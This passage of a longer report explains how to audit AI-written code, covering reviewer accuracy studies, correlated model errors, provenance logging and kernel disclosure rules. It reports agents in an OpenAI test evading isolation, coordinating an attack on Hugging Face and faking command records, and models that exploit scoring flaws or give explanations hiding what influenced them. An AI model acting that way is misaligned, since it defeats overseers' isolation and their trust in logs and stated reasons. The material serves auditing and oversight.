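A sequence of events doesn't show what would have happened without one of them. The market was already nervous about Greek government debt, and nobody could rerun the afternoon without the large sale. Records of completed trades also omit orders that traders cancelled before they led to a trade. In 2015, US authorities charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but people still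 dispute how much his orders mattered.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to work out what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the investigators' methods in unusual detail.

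The investigators had two main kinds of record. The first was a copy of the storage area where the agents left messages. It contained about 1.2 million relevant entries, mostly fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

The messages showed what the agents told one another but not why they acted, and each transcript showed only one agent's part, so METR connected the two by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that could be traced back to a single coordinating agent, often through other agents.

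The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of an agent's run but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The regulators in 2010 did not have this problem with E-mini trades, because the trade records already included their times and order.

The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI at first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily have missed agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, from a search for any agent that had used the board.

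To check whether important agents were still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the messages on the board could have come from agents outside the collection, by the rule of three. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had only a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

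Several other things stayed uncertain:

- The agents also communicated in other places. METR thinks these held a small minority of the messages but did not have copies of them all.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained commands whose record an agent had faked. All the examples that the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but a successful forgery would be much harder to notice.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators saw no successful deletions but could not rule them out.
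- There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents for most of the analysis and later found errors in it.
- OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators could not run it again to test their explanations.

They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to cover such causes and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

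An auditor can check in advance whether a company could do this kind of reconstruction. At the lender, she might pick one late fee from last month and ask the staff to trace it back through the fee program, the overnight schedule and the customer's letter. If they can't tell which version of the model read the letter, or whether the payment arrived before the fee job began, they would have the same trouble after a serious failure.

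### When component tests are enough

Checking how components work together is expensive, and an engineer could reasonably argue that the money would be better spent on testing each component. She can run thousands of component tests in minutes and get the same results tomorrow, whereas a study of how doctors use advice takes up the doctors' time and can't be repeated exactly. A failed component test also shows which component failed and who owns it, but when two companies' products fail together, each company can blame the other.

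Carlini's C compiler gives this reply some support, because his agents made progress once he could trace a failure to particular files. But testing each file separately would have missed the bugs that appeared only when two files were used together.

A component test can also give a clear but wrong result about where a fault lies. In the hospital's glucose example, the laboratory system and the diagnostic model would each pass their own tests, because the fault was that nobody had agreed on the units.

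Component tests are enough if the requirement for the whole system follows from the requirements for its parts. For that to be true, the people responsible must agree on everything that passes between the components, including units, timing and error messages, and test both sides against that agreement. The components must not affect each other in any other way, such as by competing for the same computer or changing how customers behave. Someone must also repeat the tests when a component changes. A routine that sorts five numbers meets these conditions easily, because any program that calls it needs only the same numbers back in order.

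The lender's overnight jobs don't meet these conditions yet, because the fee job depends on an order that nobody wrote down. But the lender can require the fee job to wait until the payments job has finished, and have the scheduling program enforce this. The auditor can then check the connection by testing only the scheduling program, which takes much less work than watching the whole system every night.

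Markets are harder to check this way. After the flash crash, an advisory committee wanted trading firms to show that they had tested their algorithms under volatile conditions, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Such a test could show that a program sells faster as trading increases, whatever the price. But if the firm only replays old prices, the test can't show how far the program would push the market down, because recorded prices don't react to new sales. The firm would need simulated traders that respond to the program, and the result would then depend on how well they imitated real ones.

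Nobody can test every combination in a large system. Ten components form 45 pairs, and if each component has three versions in use, there are 59,049 combinations of versions. The auditor can leave well-defined connections to component tests and spend her time on the others. She might begin by asking the lender for the written agreement behind each connection, then first test the connections whose agreements nobody can produce.

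## Using AI systems as auditors

The lender's auditor can't read 10,000 changes or test every connection between ten components, but an AI system can attempt both cheaply. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) paid from about a fifth of a cent to 12 cents for each small code change a Claude model reviewed. At those prices, 10,000 reviews would cost about $23 to $1,200.

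Companies already use AI code reviewers heavily. Within months of an order to double output at a company studied by He and colleagues, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites a GitHub post that counts 60 million reviews by GitHub's Copilot tool.

Most AI reviewers comment on a pull request before a person looks at it, and some also write and run tests. Other AI systems search code for security flaws, send a system many questions to find those that make it misbehave, or draft an audit report. Somebody then has to check what these systems produce. In January 2026, the cURL project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying outsiders to report vulnerabilities. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), low-quality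 AI-generated reports had taken up a lot of the maintainers' attention and contained few problems worth acting on.

An AI reviewer that a company runs on its own code is not an independent auditor. An outside auditor can treat the reviewer's comments as evidence or run her own AI reviewer, but either way she needs to know how many faults the reviewer misses.

### Copilot and the maintainers' workload

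GitHub introduced Copilot's reviewer in February 2025. Xu and colleagues studied its use by maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They followed 689 maintainers who began using it and compared them with 1,902 who did not. The data covered 3,937 projects, mostly in Python, up to February 2026.

The maintainers who adopted the reviewer had more work. They handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were simple programs for routine jobs such as updating dependencies, so the study provides little evidence about coding agents.

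When Copilot had reviewed them, pull requests from people merged slightly faster and those from automated accounts merged more slowly. The advantage for people's pull requests shrank as the changes got longer. Xu and colleagues did not count the defects that Copilot caught. They treat merging as a rough sign of quality, but a quick merge could also mean that the maintainer trusted Copilot and read less. The maintainers also chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have adopted it because they expected more work.

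### How many faults AI reviewers catch

Shen and colleagues collected 90 patches that coding agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests for those problems, but stronger tests and a comparison with the official fixes showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

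| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 6–9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 6–20% |

Even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. These were hard cases because all of them had already passed a set of tests. Some acceptances may also have been right, because for 32 of the 55 the problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI to review each change, so they have little reason to exaggerate the misses.

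*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a reviewer's comments identified a known defect, using 174 pull requests that had each introduced one into an open-source Python project. Four language models each reviewed the code in a single pass, and again with a step in which the model criticised and revised its own review. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some other way, so a team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments would badly overrate its ability to catch defects. The models in this test were older than those in Shen's, and newer ones may do better.

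False alarms matter more when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of the lender's 10,000 changes are faulty, and the auditor's AI reviewer performs as Opus did at high effort. It will flag 55 of the faulty changes and about 594 of the sound ones (6% of 9,900), so only about one in twelve flagged changes will be faulty. The flags are still a good way to choose what to read, because 649 changes picked at random would include only six or seven faulty ones. But the reviewer would approve the other 45 faulty changes. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from two rejections out of 35, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

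### Seventy-one auditors with AI assistants

AI can also help people question a running system. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students to find failures in an AI shopping assistant, such as advice to replace a medicine with a herbal supplement. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI agents. One agent suggested questions to send, another flagged possible failures in the answers, and the third drafted the report. About half the students worked with the agents first.

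With the agents' help, the average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. The students also tried a wider range of attacks. Some found the suggestions useful for getting started, while others noticed they had begun writing their own questions in the style of the suggestions.

The students themselves judged whether an attack had succeeded, and when they used the agents, they read an agent's assessment first. Part of the increase may therefore come from students being more willing to call something a failure. The flagging agent reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. The students kept its category for 264 of these and its severity rating for 222, and they submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged.

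The totals suggest that some students accepted severity ratings they didn't agree with. The students rated 133 exchanges as high or critical in severity but counted only 51 as successful attacks, so at least 82 of those ratings went to attacks they thought had failed.

### When two reviewers miss the same defects

A company might hope to make up for one weak reviewer by adding another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose some code contains 1,000 defects and each of two reviewers misses 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 20% of what the first missed, and the share that gets past both is

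0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

or 4%. If the second instead misses 60% of what the first missed, the share is

0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

or 12%.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers catch the defect | 640 | 720 |
| Only one catches it | 320 | 160 |
| Both miss it | 40 | 120 |

Each reviewer catches 800 defects in either case, so their individual scores don't reveal the problem. Comparing their lists can hide it. A standard way to estimate a total from two incomplete lists is to multiply their lengths and divide by the number of items they have in common. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, this gives 800 × 800 ÷ 640 = 1,000, the correct total. If they share mistakes, it gives 800 × 800 ÷ 720, or about 889. The two reviewers have found 880 defects between them, so the auditor would conclude that about nine remain when the actual number is 120.

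Engineers faced the same question when they tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program. This method, called N-version programming, runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer, so it works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether versions do fail independently, using 27 versions written by students at two universities who had no contact with one another. Each version used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had first passed 200 tests, yet they failed together so often that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failure with 99% confidence.

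Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated.

One mistake in geometry was the main cause. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can hold them all. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

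These experiments tested models as authors, and a model might notice an error in review that it would have made itself. Shen and colleagues also had their three models review three further patches, two of them wrong, at every effort setting, and all 27 reviews accepted the patch. When they had Opus repeat 20 reviews, it never changed its verdict, so asking the same model again may add very little.

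Language models share mistakes outside programming as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

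Shared errors can also produce self-preference, in which a model overrates its own output or that of closely related models. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some especially overrated models from their own company. This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct, and related models are more likely to give that answer. A coding agent reviewing its own code may likewise approve a mistake because it would make the same mistake again.

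### Tests by the author of the code

Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness, although a passing test looks more objective than an opinion. These tests can catch slips, such as typing 50% when the agent meant to charge 5%, because running the program produces a result the agent didn't expect. They are much less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because the agent writes both the program and its tests from the same misreading of the request.

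Even tests written by other people can leave large gaps. The usual tests for the Django patches belong to a public collection of programming problems, and people had screened them for fairness. Shen and colleagues report that stronger tests rejected 18.6% of the patches in that collection that had passed the original tests.

An auditor should therefore find out who wrote the lender's tests and what they worked from. She can ask a person, or an agent that hasn't seen the code, to write new tests from the specification alone. This removes errors that come from copying the code's behaviour, but not errors that the specification makes likely, so a second agent might well repeat the circle mistake.

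### Making the second check different

Using a reviewer from a different developer than the model that wrote the code seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on another. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had both failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent tool and in 55% of pairs from different tools.

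Even a small difference can help, because a second opinion can be useful without being fully independent. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. This drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because one very bad version caused more than half of all the individual failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting overrules a single bad version, but it can't help when two of the three make the same mistake.

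Tools such as a compiler, a proof checker or a comparison with the lender's old fee program offer a bigger change, because their results don't depend on a model's judgment. Shen and colleagues cite research in which checkers that ran code and checkers that only read it had different strengths and worked best together. The auditor should still look at how a reviewer uses its tools, because a model can omit a necessary test, such as one for December, or misread the results of the tests it runs.

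### Planting known defects

An auditor can directly measure how often two AI reviewers miss the same defects by planting the defects herself. She copies 400 of the lender's past changes, so that nothing reaches customers, and puts one defect into each of 200 copies. She then gives all 400 to both reviewers without telling them which she altered. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 of the planted defects, including 24 that both miss. The second reviewer missed 60% of what the first missed, and 12% of the planted defects got past both. Given the sample size, the true rate at which both miss defects like these is probably between 8% and 17%.

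The 200 unaltered changes give a false-alarm rate, though a person has to check each alarm in case the reviewer has found a real fault. The test also requires deciding whether a comment identifies the planted defect. Pereira and colleagues used language models for this and checked one against three experienced developers on 60 comments. The model matched the majority of the developers 72% of the time, but pairs of developers agreed only 48% to 75% of the time. Planting each defect at a known line, with a written description, should make these decisions easier.

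The result depends on which mistakes the auditor plants. If she only sets fees to zero or deletes whole checks, both reviewers will look better than they are. She should include plausible mistakes of purpose, such as a waiver that has a tidy comment but that no policy supports. She can also use real mistakes, as Pereira and colleagues did. To do this, she finds changes that the lender later had to repair and shows the reviewers the code as it was before the repair.

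The lender's private code has an advantage over public examples, which a model may have seen in training. Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the descriptions of the Django problems and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the descriptions. Reviews that seemed to draw on such memories accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews, although the remembered problems may have been harder.

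A supplier's own accuracy figures are a poor substitute for this test. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites an industry critique titled "Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins". The auditor should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or the lender changes its effort setting, since either can change what the reviewer misses.

### Judgments to leave with people

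An AI reviewer can find the December rule and list every payment it affects, but it can't decide whether the lender wants the rule. Park and colleagues divided their audit in the same way. The AI agents could suggest attacks, flag failures, draft reports and sort the finished reports into groups. People chose which questions to send, read the answers and made the final decision about each failure. Specialists at the company would decide which findings needed action.

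The 150 unedited reports suggest that giving a person the final decision is not enough. Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to think about and help that gives them a conclusion. The suggested attacks left the students with choices to make, whereas the flags and drafts mostly needed only their agreement. An auditor could guard against simply agreeing with the agent by writing down her own verdict before she sees the agent's, though the study did not test this.

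The shopping assistant and the agents that audited it also ran on models from the same family, Gemini 2.5, so a failure that both missed could have gone undetected unless a student noticed it. Park and colleagues interviewed four specialists who evaluate AI systems for online shops. One worried that a model used to audit another might reproduce its own blind spots. Another said of the change in their work, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The specialists wanted to know how current the agents' attacks were, and to rerun a successful attack after a repair.

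People also need to read some of the changes the AI reviewer approved. If the lender's staff look only at flagged changes, they will never see the 45 faulty ones among the 9,351 that the reviewer approved in the earlier example. A random sample of 600 approved changes would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 45. If the person reading recognises the fault, the auditor can add it to her set of known defects and check whether the second reviewer misses it too.

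## Keeping records that replace a designer's account

Whoever decides whether to keep the December rule will want to know how it got there. The manager remembers asking for fewer complaints, and the engineer remembers that the tests passed. If the lender had kept a record while the agent was working, the auditor could look up much of what she now has to reconstruct. She would want it to answer five questions:

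- What did somebody ask for, in their own words, and what other instructions did the agent have?
- Which agent did the work, and which version of which model did it use?
- What did it try and reject, and what led it to reject each attempt?
- Which checks ran on the final version, who wrote them, and what were the results?
- Who approved the change, and what did that person look at?

The list leaves out the reason for the program's present design, because there may not be one. Git records only a little of the rest, because the agent's instructions and failed attempts may exist only on a developer's computer or a supplier's server. Two systems published in 2026 are meant to keep more of this history as the code is written.

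### AuditCoder

Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026), in *AuditCoder*, describe a group of AI agents that produce a program and its record together:

1. A planning agent divides the task into subtasks. Before any code exists, each subtask gets a permanent identifier, a goal and a contract, which states what the code will receive and what it must return.
2. Other agents write the code. The system assigns every piece of code to exactly one subtask and keeps that assignment when it assembles the program.
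3. The system checks the subtasks and runs the whole program. It files each result under the subtask's identifier and the version of the code. It also notes whether the result came from running the code or from a language model's opinion of it.
4. If a test fails, fixed rules use these results to decide which subtask, or branch of related subtasks, is probably at fault. If the evidence is too weak, the system attempts no repair.
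5. An agent rewrites only that part, and the system repeats all the tests. It keeps the new version only if the results improve, and it logs the attempt either way.

In one example, a program handles travel passes, and a seven-day pass should cover both day 1 and day 7. The code for subtask S2 drops day 1 too early. A check has already flagged S2's code, so when the program gives a wrong answer, the rules select S2 for repair. A reviewer can later use the identifier S2 to find the plan, the faulty code, the check's result and the new code.

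The researchers tested the system on 200 short programming problems. With a DeepSeek model, 148 programs passed at first. The system tried to repair 44 of the other 52, and 30 of the repairs passed tests it had not seen. It undid the remaining 14.

The paper's most prominent figure for the records is 97.25%, the average share of the lowest-level subtasks whose records had something in each of four fields: code, contract, source of inputs, and check results. It doesn't measure whether the entries were right. The check results field counts as filled even if the check rejected the code, and in these tests every check of a single subtask was a language model's opinion. Fifteen of the 200 records also failed a structural test for faults such as references to nonexistent subtasks.

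In one of the paper's examples, a tidy record accompanies wrong code. The program has to arrange the numbers from 1 to N so that the longest rising or falling sequence among them has exactly K numbers, which is impossible if K is larger than N. The code shown accepts any request where K × K is at least N, so it accepts N = 5 and K = 6. Huang and colleagues point out the fault and add that the example omits part of the program.

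To test whether the rules choose the right place to repair, the researchers planted 100 faults. The system selected a region for 93 of them, and 88 of those regions contained the fault. It repaired 85 faults, while two systems without such records repaired 86 and 87, so the records did not make repair more successful. Its repairs also used 8–13% more tokens (the units of text that suppliers charge for) than theirs. The paper doesn't compare the full cost of producing a program.

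For repairs, the system allowed changes to 22% of the subtasks on average, but the repairs it kept changed about 56% of the program's lines, so a reviewer might still have to reread half the program. The researchers did not test large codebases or measure whether the records help people review code.

For the late-fee program, such a record could show that the December waiver was in the plan before any agent wrote code. The auditor would then know that the waiver wasn't a coding error, but not whether a person had chosen it, because the planner was also a model.

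### TraceCoder

TraceCoder keeps a history for each fragment of a program, typically a few lines. Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCoder*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes a first version of the program. It or a second model then reads the code and writes tests for it.
2. The system runs the tests. For each failure, a model receives the error and the current code, and returns a corrected version with an explanation.
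3. The system compares the two versions. It marks each replaced fragment as disabled instead of deleting it, and links the new fragment to the old one.
4. It attaches the failed test, the round number and the exact error text to each changed fragment. It stores the model's explanation in a separate table.
5. It repeats this until every test passes or it has used six rounds.

TraceCoder labels each fragment with a short string of characters. Line numbers would work poorly because inserting one line renumbers all those below it, but TraceCoder can always make a new string that sorts between two others, as 1.5 fits between 1 and 2. Unchanged fragments therefore keep their labels, and an auditor can rebuild the program as it stood after any round.

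The separate tables are useful because they contain different kinds of evidence. The system copies the error text directly from the test run, whereas the explanation is only the model's unverified output.

The researchers tried TraceCoder on small tasks such as converting temperatures. In a test on 20 tasks using only Gemini 2.0 Flash, an average of 20.7% of a program's fragments could be traced to a recorded failure. In a later test on 30 tasks, Grok-3-beta wrote the code, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests, and the average was 30.0%. Part of the difference may come from changes to TraceCoder between the two tests.

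The history contains no reason for the other 70–80% of fragments. Alssadi and colleagues treat an empty history as a sign that the model wrote the fragment correctly the first time, but their results suggest that some of these fragments may have been faulty and never repaired. Four of the Gemini tasks used all six rounds and ended with no history for any fragment. Gemini often sent replies that the system couldn't read, and the system then made no repair.

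Even when a history exists, it can be misleading. The models sometimes wrote tests with wrong expected answers, so a fragment could have changed to satisfy a faulty test. The paper doesn't explain why seven of the 18 programs that reportedly needed no repair rounds in the second test still had a history for a quarter of their fragments.

If the December rule was in the agent's first draft and no test failed because of it, TraceCoder would have recorded nothing about it. Its records show how code changed under testing, so they are least informative about choices that nobody tested.

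### What projects ask contributors to disclose

Most projects have nothing like these systems and depend on contributors to say when they used AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories for rules on AI, found them in 245, and added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI for writing code, and 48.8% required contributors to disclose it. That is about 137 policies, so at most 7% of the 2,000 repositories required disclosure.

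*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study of 118 policies by the same researchers, found a similar share, 51%. Among the projects it covers, Spec Kit, a GitHub project, requires contributors to disclose any kind of AI assistance, while the database project ClickHouse says they don't have to. Projects also disagree about what to disclose. Of the requirements that Hora and colleagues counted, 46% were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 32.8% for the agent's name and 13% for the extent of its use.

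*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) found that very few projects ask for the prompts. It argues that disclosure mainly helps reviewers decide how closely to look at a change. For that purpose, "I used an agent" may be enough. An auditor examining the change a year later also needs the prompts and the model version.

A shared format could help with part of this. Agent Trace, an open format that the company behind Cursor proposed in January 2026, links ranges of code to the model that wrote them and to the conversation that produced them. The link to the conversation works only if someone keeps the conversation.

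### The Linux kernel's tag

In the first version of its *AI Coding Assistants* documentation, the Linux kernel project asked contributors to add a standard "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the exact model version. The project gave up this label in less than a year.

In July 2026, a kernel developer asked why the project needed so much detail. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied on the project's mailing list that he recalled two reasons. Developers could find the commits that might be affected if a copyright ruling went against a particular model, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain security flaw. He didn't know whether either use would prove practical. Theodore Ts'o, in a message that Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) quoted, objected that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were not public.

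Later that month, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. The shorter form was adopted in the Linux kernel documentation, although it could no longer serve either of the purposes he had recalled.

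Few contributors used the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN found the tag on 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%, in the cycle leading to Linux 7.3. Nobody knows how many of the changes involved AI. If half did, contributors labelled about one in five of the changes that involved AI. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* adds that many contributors didn't know about the requirement and others left the tag out on purpose.

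On 8 October, senior maintainers agreed at a meeting to drop the tag, which is no longer requested in the Linux kernel documentation. A person must still review AI-generated code and add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify their right to submit it. AI agents must not add this line. The line gives an auditor the person's name, but it doesn't prove that the person read the code.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also asks for much of what an auditor would want. It asks contributors to say which tools they used, which parts those tools affected and how they tested the result, and to include the prompts if there were only a few or summarise a longer session. But this also depends on people volunteering the information. Participants at the October meeting suggested putting it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches. Cover letters normally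 stay in the mailing list's archive, so an auditor with only a copy of the code may not see them.

Unlike the kernel project, the lender controls its employees' tools, so it can have those tools log the agent, model and prompts automatically instead of relying on people to remember a tag.

### Whether a model's explanation can serve as a reason

An agent will usually give reasons when asked, and it may put them in the commit message without being asked. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that kernel developers have secured a budget to use Meta's models to review patches and to write and edit commit messages. A model that writes the message from the finished patch alone can describe the change, but it has to guess the author's reasons.

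A worked example in the TraceCoder paper shows how easily a false reason could enter a record. In the history of a program that converts numbers to Roman numerals, the reason given for one change is that a loop stopped too early on 3999. But the original code, as printed, handles 3999 correctly. It subtracts 1,000 three times, then 900, 90 and 9, and returns MMMCMXCIX. Alssadi and colleagues say that their examples are illustrative and don't reproduce the exact code, so this isn't evidence of how often models give false reasons. Still, the reason sounds sensible, and a reader who didn't run the program would probably accept it.

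To test whether a model's stated reasons are accurate, researchers have secretly given it something that influences its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They compared answers to the same question with and without a hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings their reasoning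 mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

In another experiment that year, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 internally. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

All these models are old now, and newer ones may report their reasons more faithfully. The experiments also used short questions with known influences, whereas a coding agent may work for hours and read hundreds of files. But an auditor usually can't run such a test on a past session, so she can't tell whether a particular explanation is faithful.

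The software that runs an agent can log each file the agent opens, each command it runs and each result, without relying on the model's own account. Suppose the agent says it allowed an extra day because bank transfers are slow in December. The auditor can check the log for whether the agent read anything about bank transfers. If it didn't, the idea may have come from the model's training, or the model may have made it up afterwards.

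She can still test the explanation. If December transfers are slow, the lender's payment records should show that many customers who paid one day late had sent the money on time. That would give the lender a reason to keep the rule, whatever caused the agent to write it.

An agent can fake log entries, as METR found when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The lender should therefore have separate software write the log and store it where the agent can't change it.

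### What model cards and system cards record

The auditor can learn more about the agent's model from the documents the model's maker publishes. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to describe a model's uses and limits, the data behind it, and its test results for different groups of people. A system card covers a model together with its safeguards and usually reports tests for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their major models, and some of these cards are hundreds of pages long.

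Many models have much less documentation, and those on Hugging Face often have an incomplete model card or none. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment led by Stanford researchers, covers the large developers. In 2025 their average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the criteria had changed. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models.

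Even a complete card describes only the model in general. An auditor might learn from it that the agent's model often misreads vague requests, which would be a good reason to look closely at the manager's request. But the card can't contain anything about the session that produced the December rule.

### Design choices under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and state what the system is designed to optimise for.

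The late-fee program is probably not a high-risk system, but an AI system that assesses people's creditworthiness generally is. Suppose the lender builds one, and an automated search decides how much weight to give to the length of a person's employment. The provider has to document a choice that nobody made. It could ask a language model for a reason, and the result would probably read well, but the provider would have no grounds for believing it. A truthful entry might read:

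> An automated search selected a weight of 0.37 from 40,000 candidates because it gave the most accurate predictions on loans from 2021 to 2024. We know of no other reason for this exact value. Weights from 0.3 to 0.45 performed almost as well. We chose the measure of accuracy, excluded postcodes from the data, and adopted the result after testing it on loans from 2025.

The entry records people's reasons for their decisions, including the decision to accept the result. It also fits Kroll's view that whoever deploys a system should explain why it is suitable. It is less certain whether a regulator would accept the entry as a "rationale". A provider that had never tested other weights, or could not explain why it chose that measure of accuracy, would have much less to write.

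### A record of one change

For the December rule, the lender could have kept a record like this invented one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "We get too many complaints about late fees over the holidays. Can we cut them down?" (branch manager, 3 March) |
| Other instructions | The team's standard instruction file, version 12 |
| Agent and model | Name and exact version of each, logged automatically |
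| Material read | Fee program, its tests, 40 complaint emails |
| Attempt 1 | No late fees in December. Failed an old test that charges a fee for a payment 30 days late |
| Attempt 2 | No fee up to three days late in December. Failed an old test with a payment due on 10 December and made on the 12th |
| Attempt 3 | No fee one day late in December. Passed |
| Final checks | 212 old tests and 14 new ones by the agent, all passed |
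| Agent's explanation | "One day allows for slow bank transfers during the holidays" |
| Approval | Engineer, 4 March. Opened two of the five changed files, no comments |
| Reason from a person for "December" and "one day" | None recorded |

The failed attempts explain the one-day figure better than the agent does. The agent first tried three days, but gave up on it because an old test used a payment two days late. Whoever wrote that test may have picked the dates at random. The log also shows that the agent read nothing about bank policy. Some of the complaint emails might mention slow transfers, so the auditor should read them. She still doesn't know whether the rule is good, but she can tell the manager that nobody asked for it and show him the test that led to it.

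Such records take up little space. TraceCoder's databases averaged 46.8 KB with Gemini, even though the history was more than five times as large as the code. At that size, records of the lender's 10,000 changes a year would fill less than half a gigabyte. Full logs of long sessions would be much larger, and they might contain passwords or customers' letters, so the lender would have to control who can read them.

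Reading them takes far more work. At ten minutes each, 10,000 records would take almost 1,700 hours, or about a year of one person's work, but nobody needs to read them all. The auditor can read the records for the changes she has already picked by risk or at random, and the lender's staff can read others when something goes wrong.

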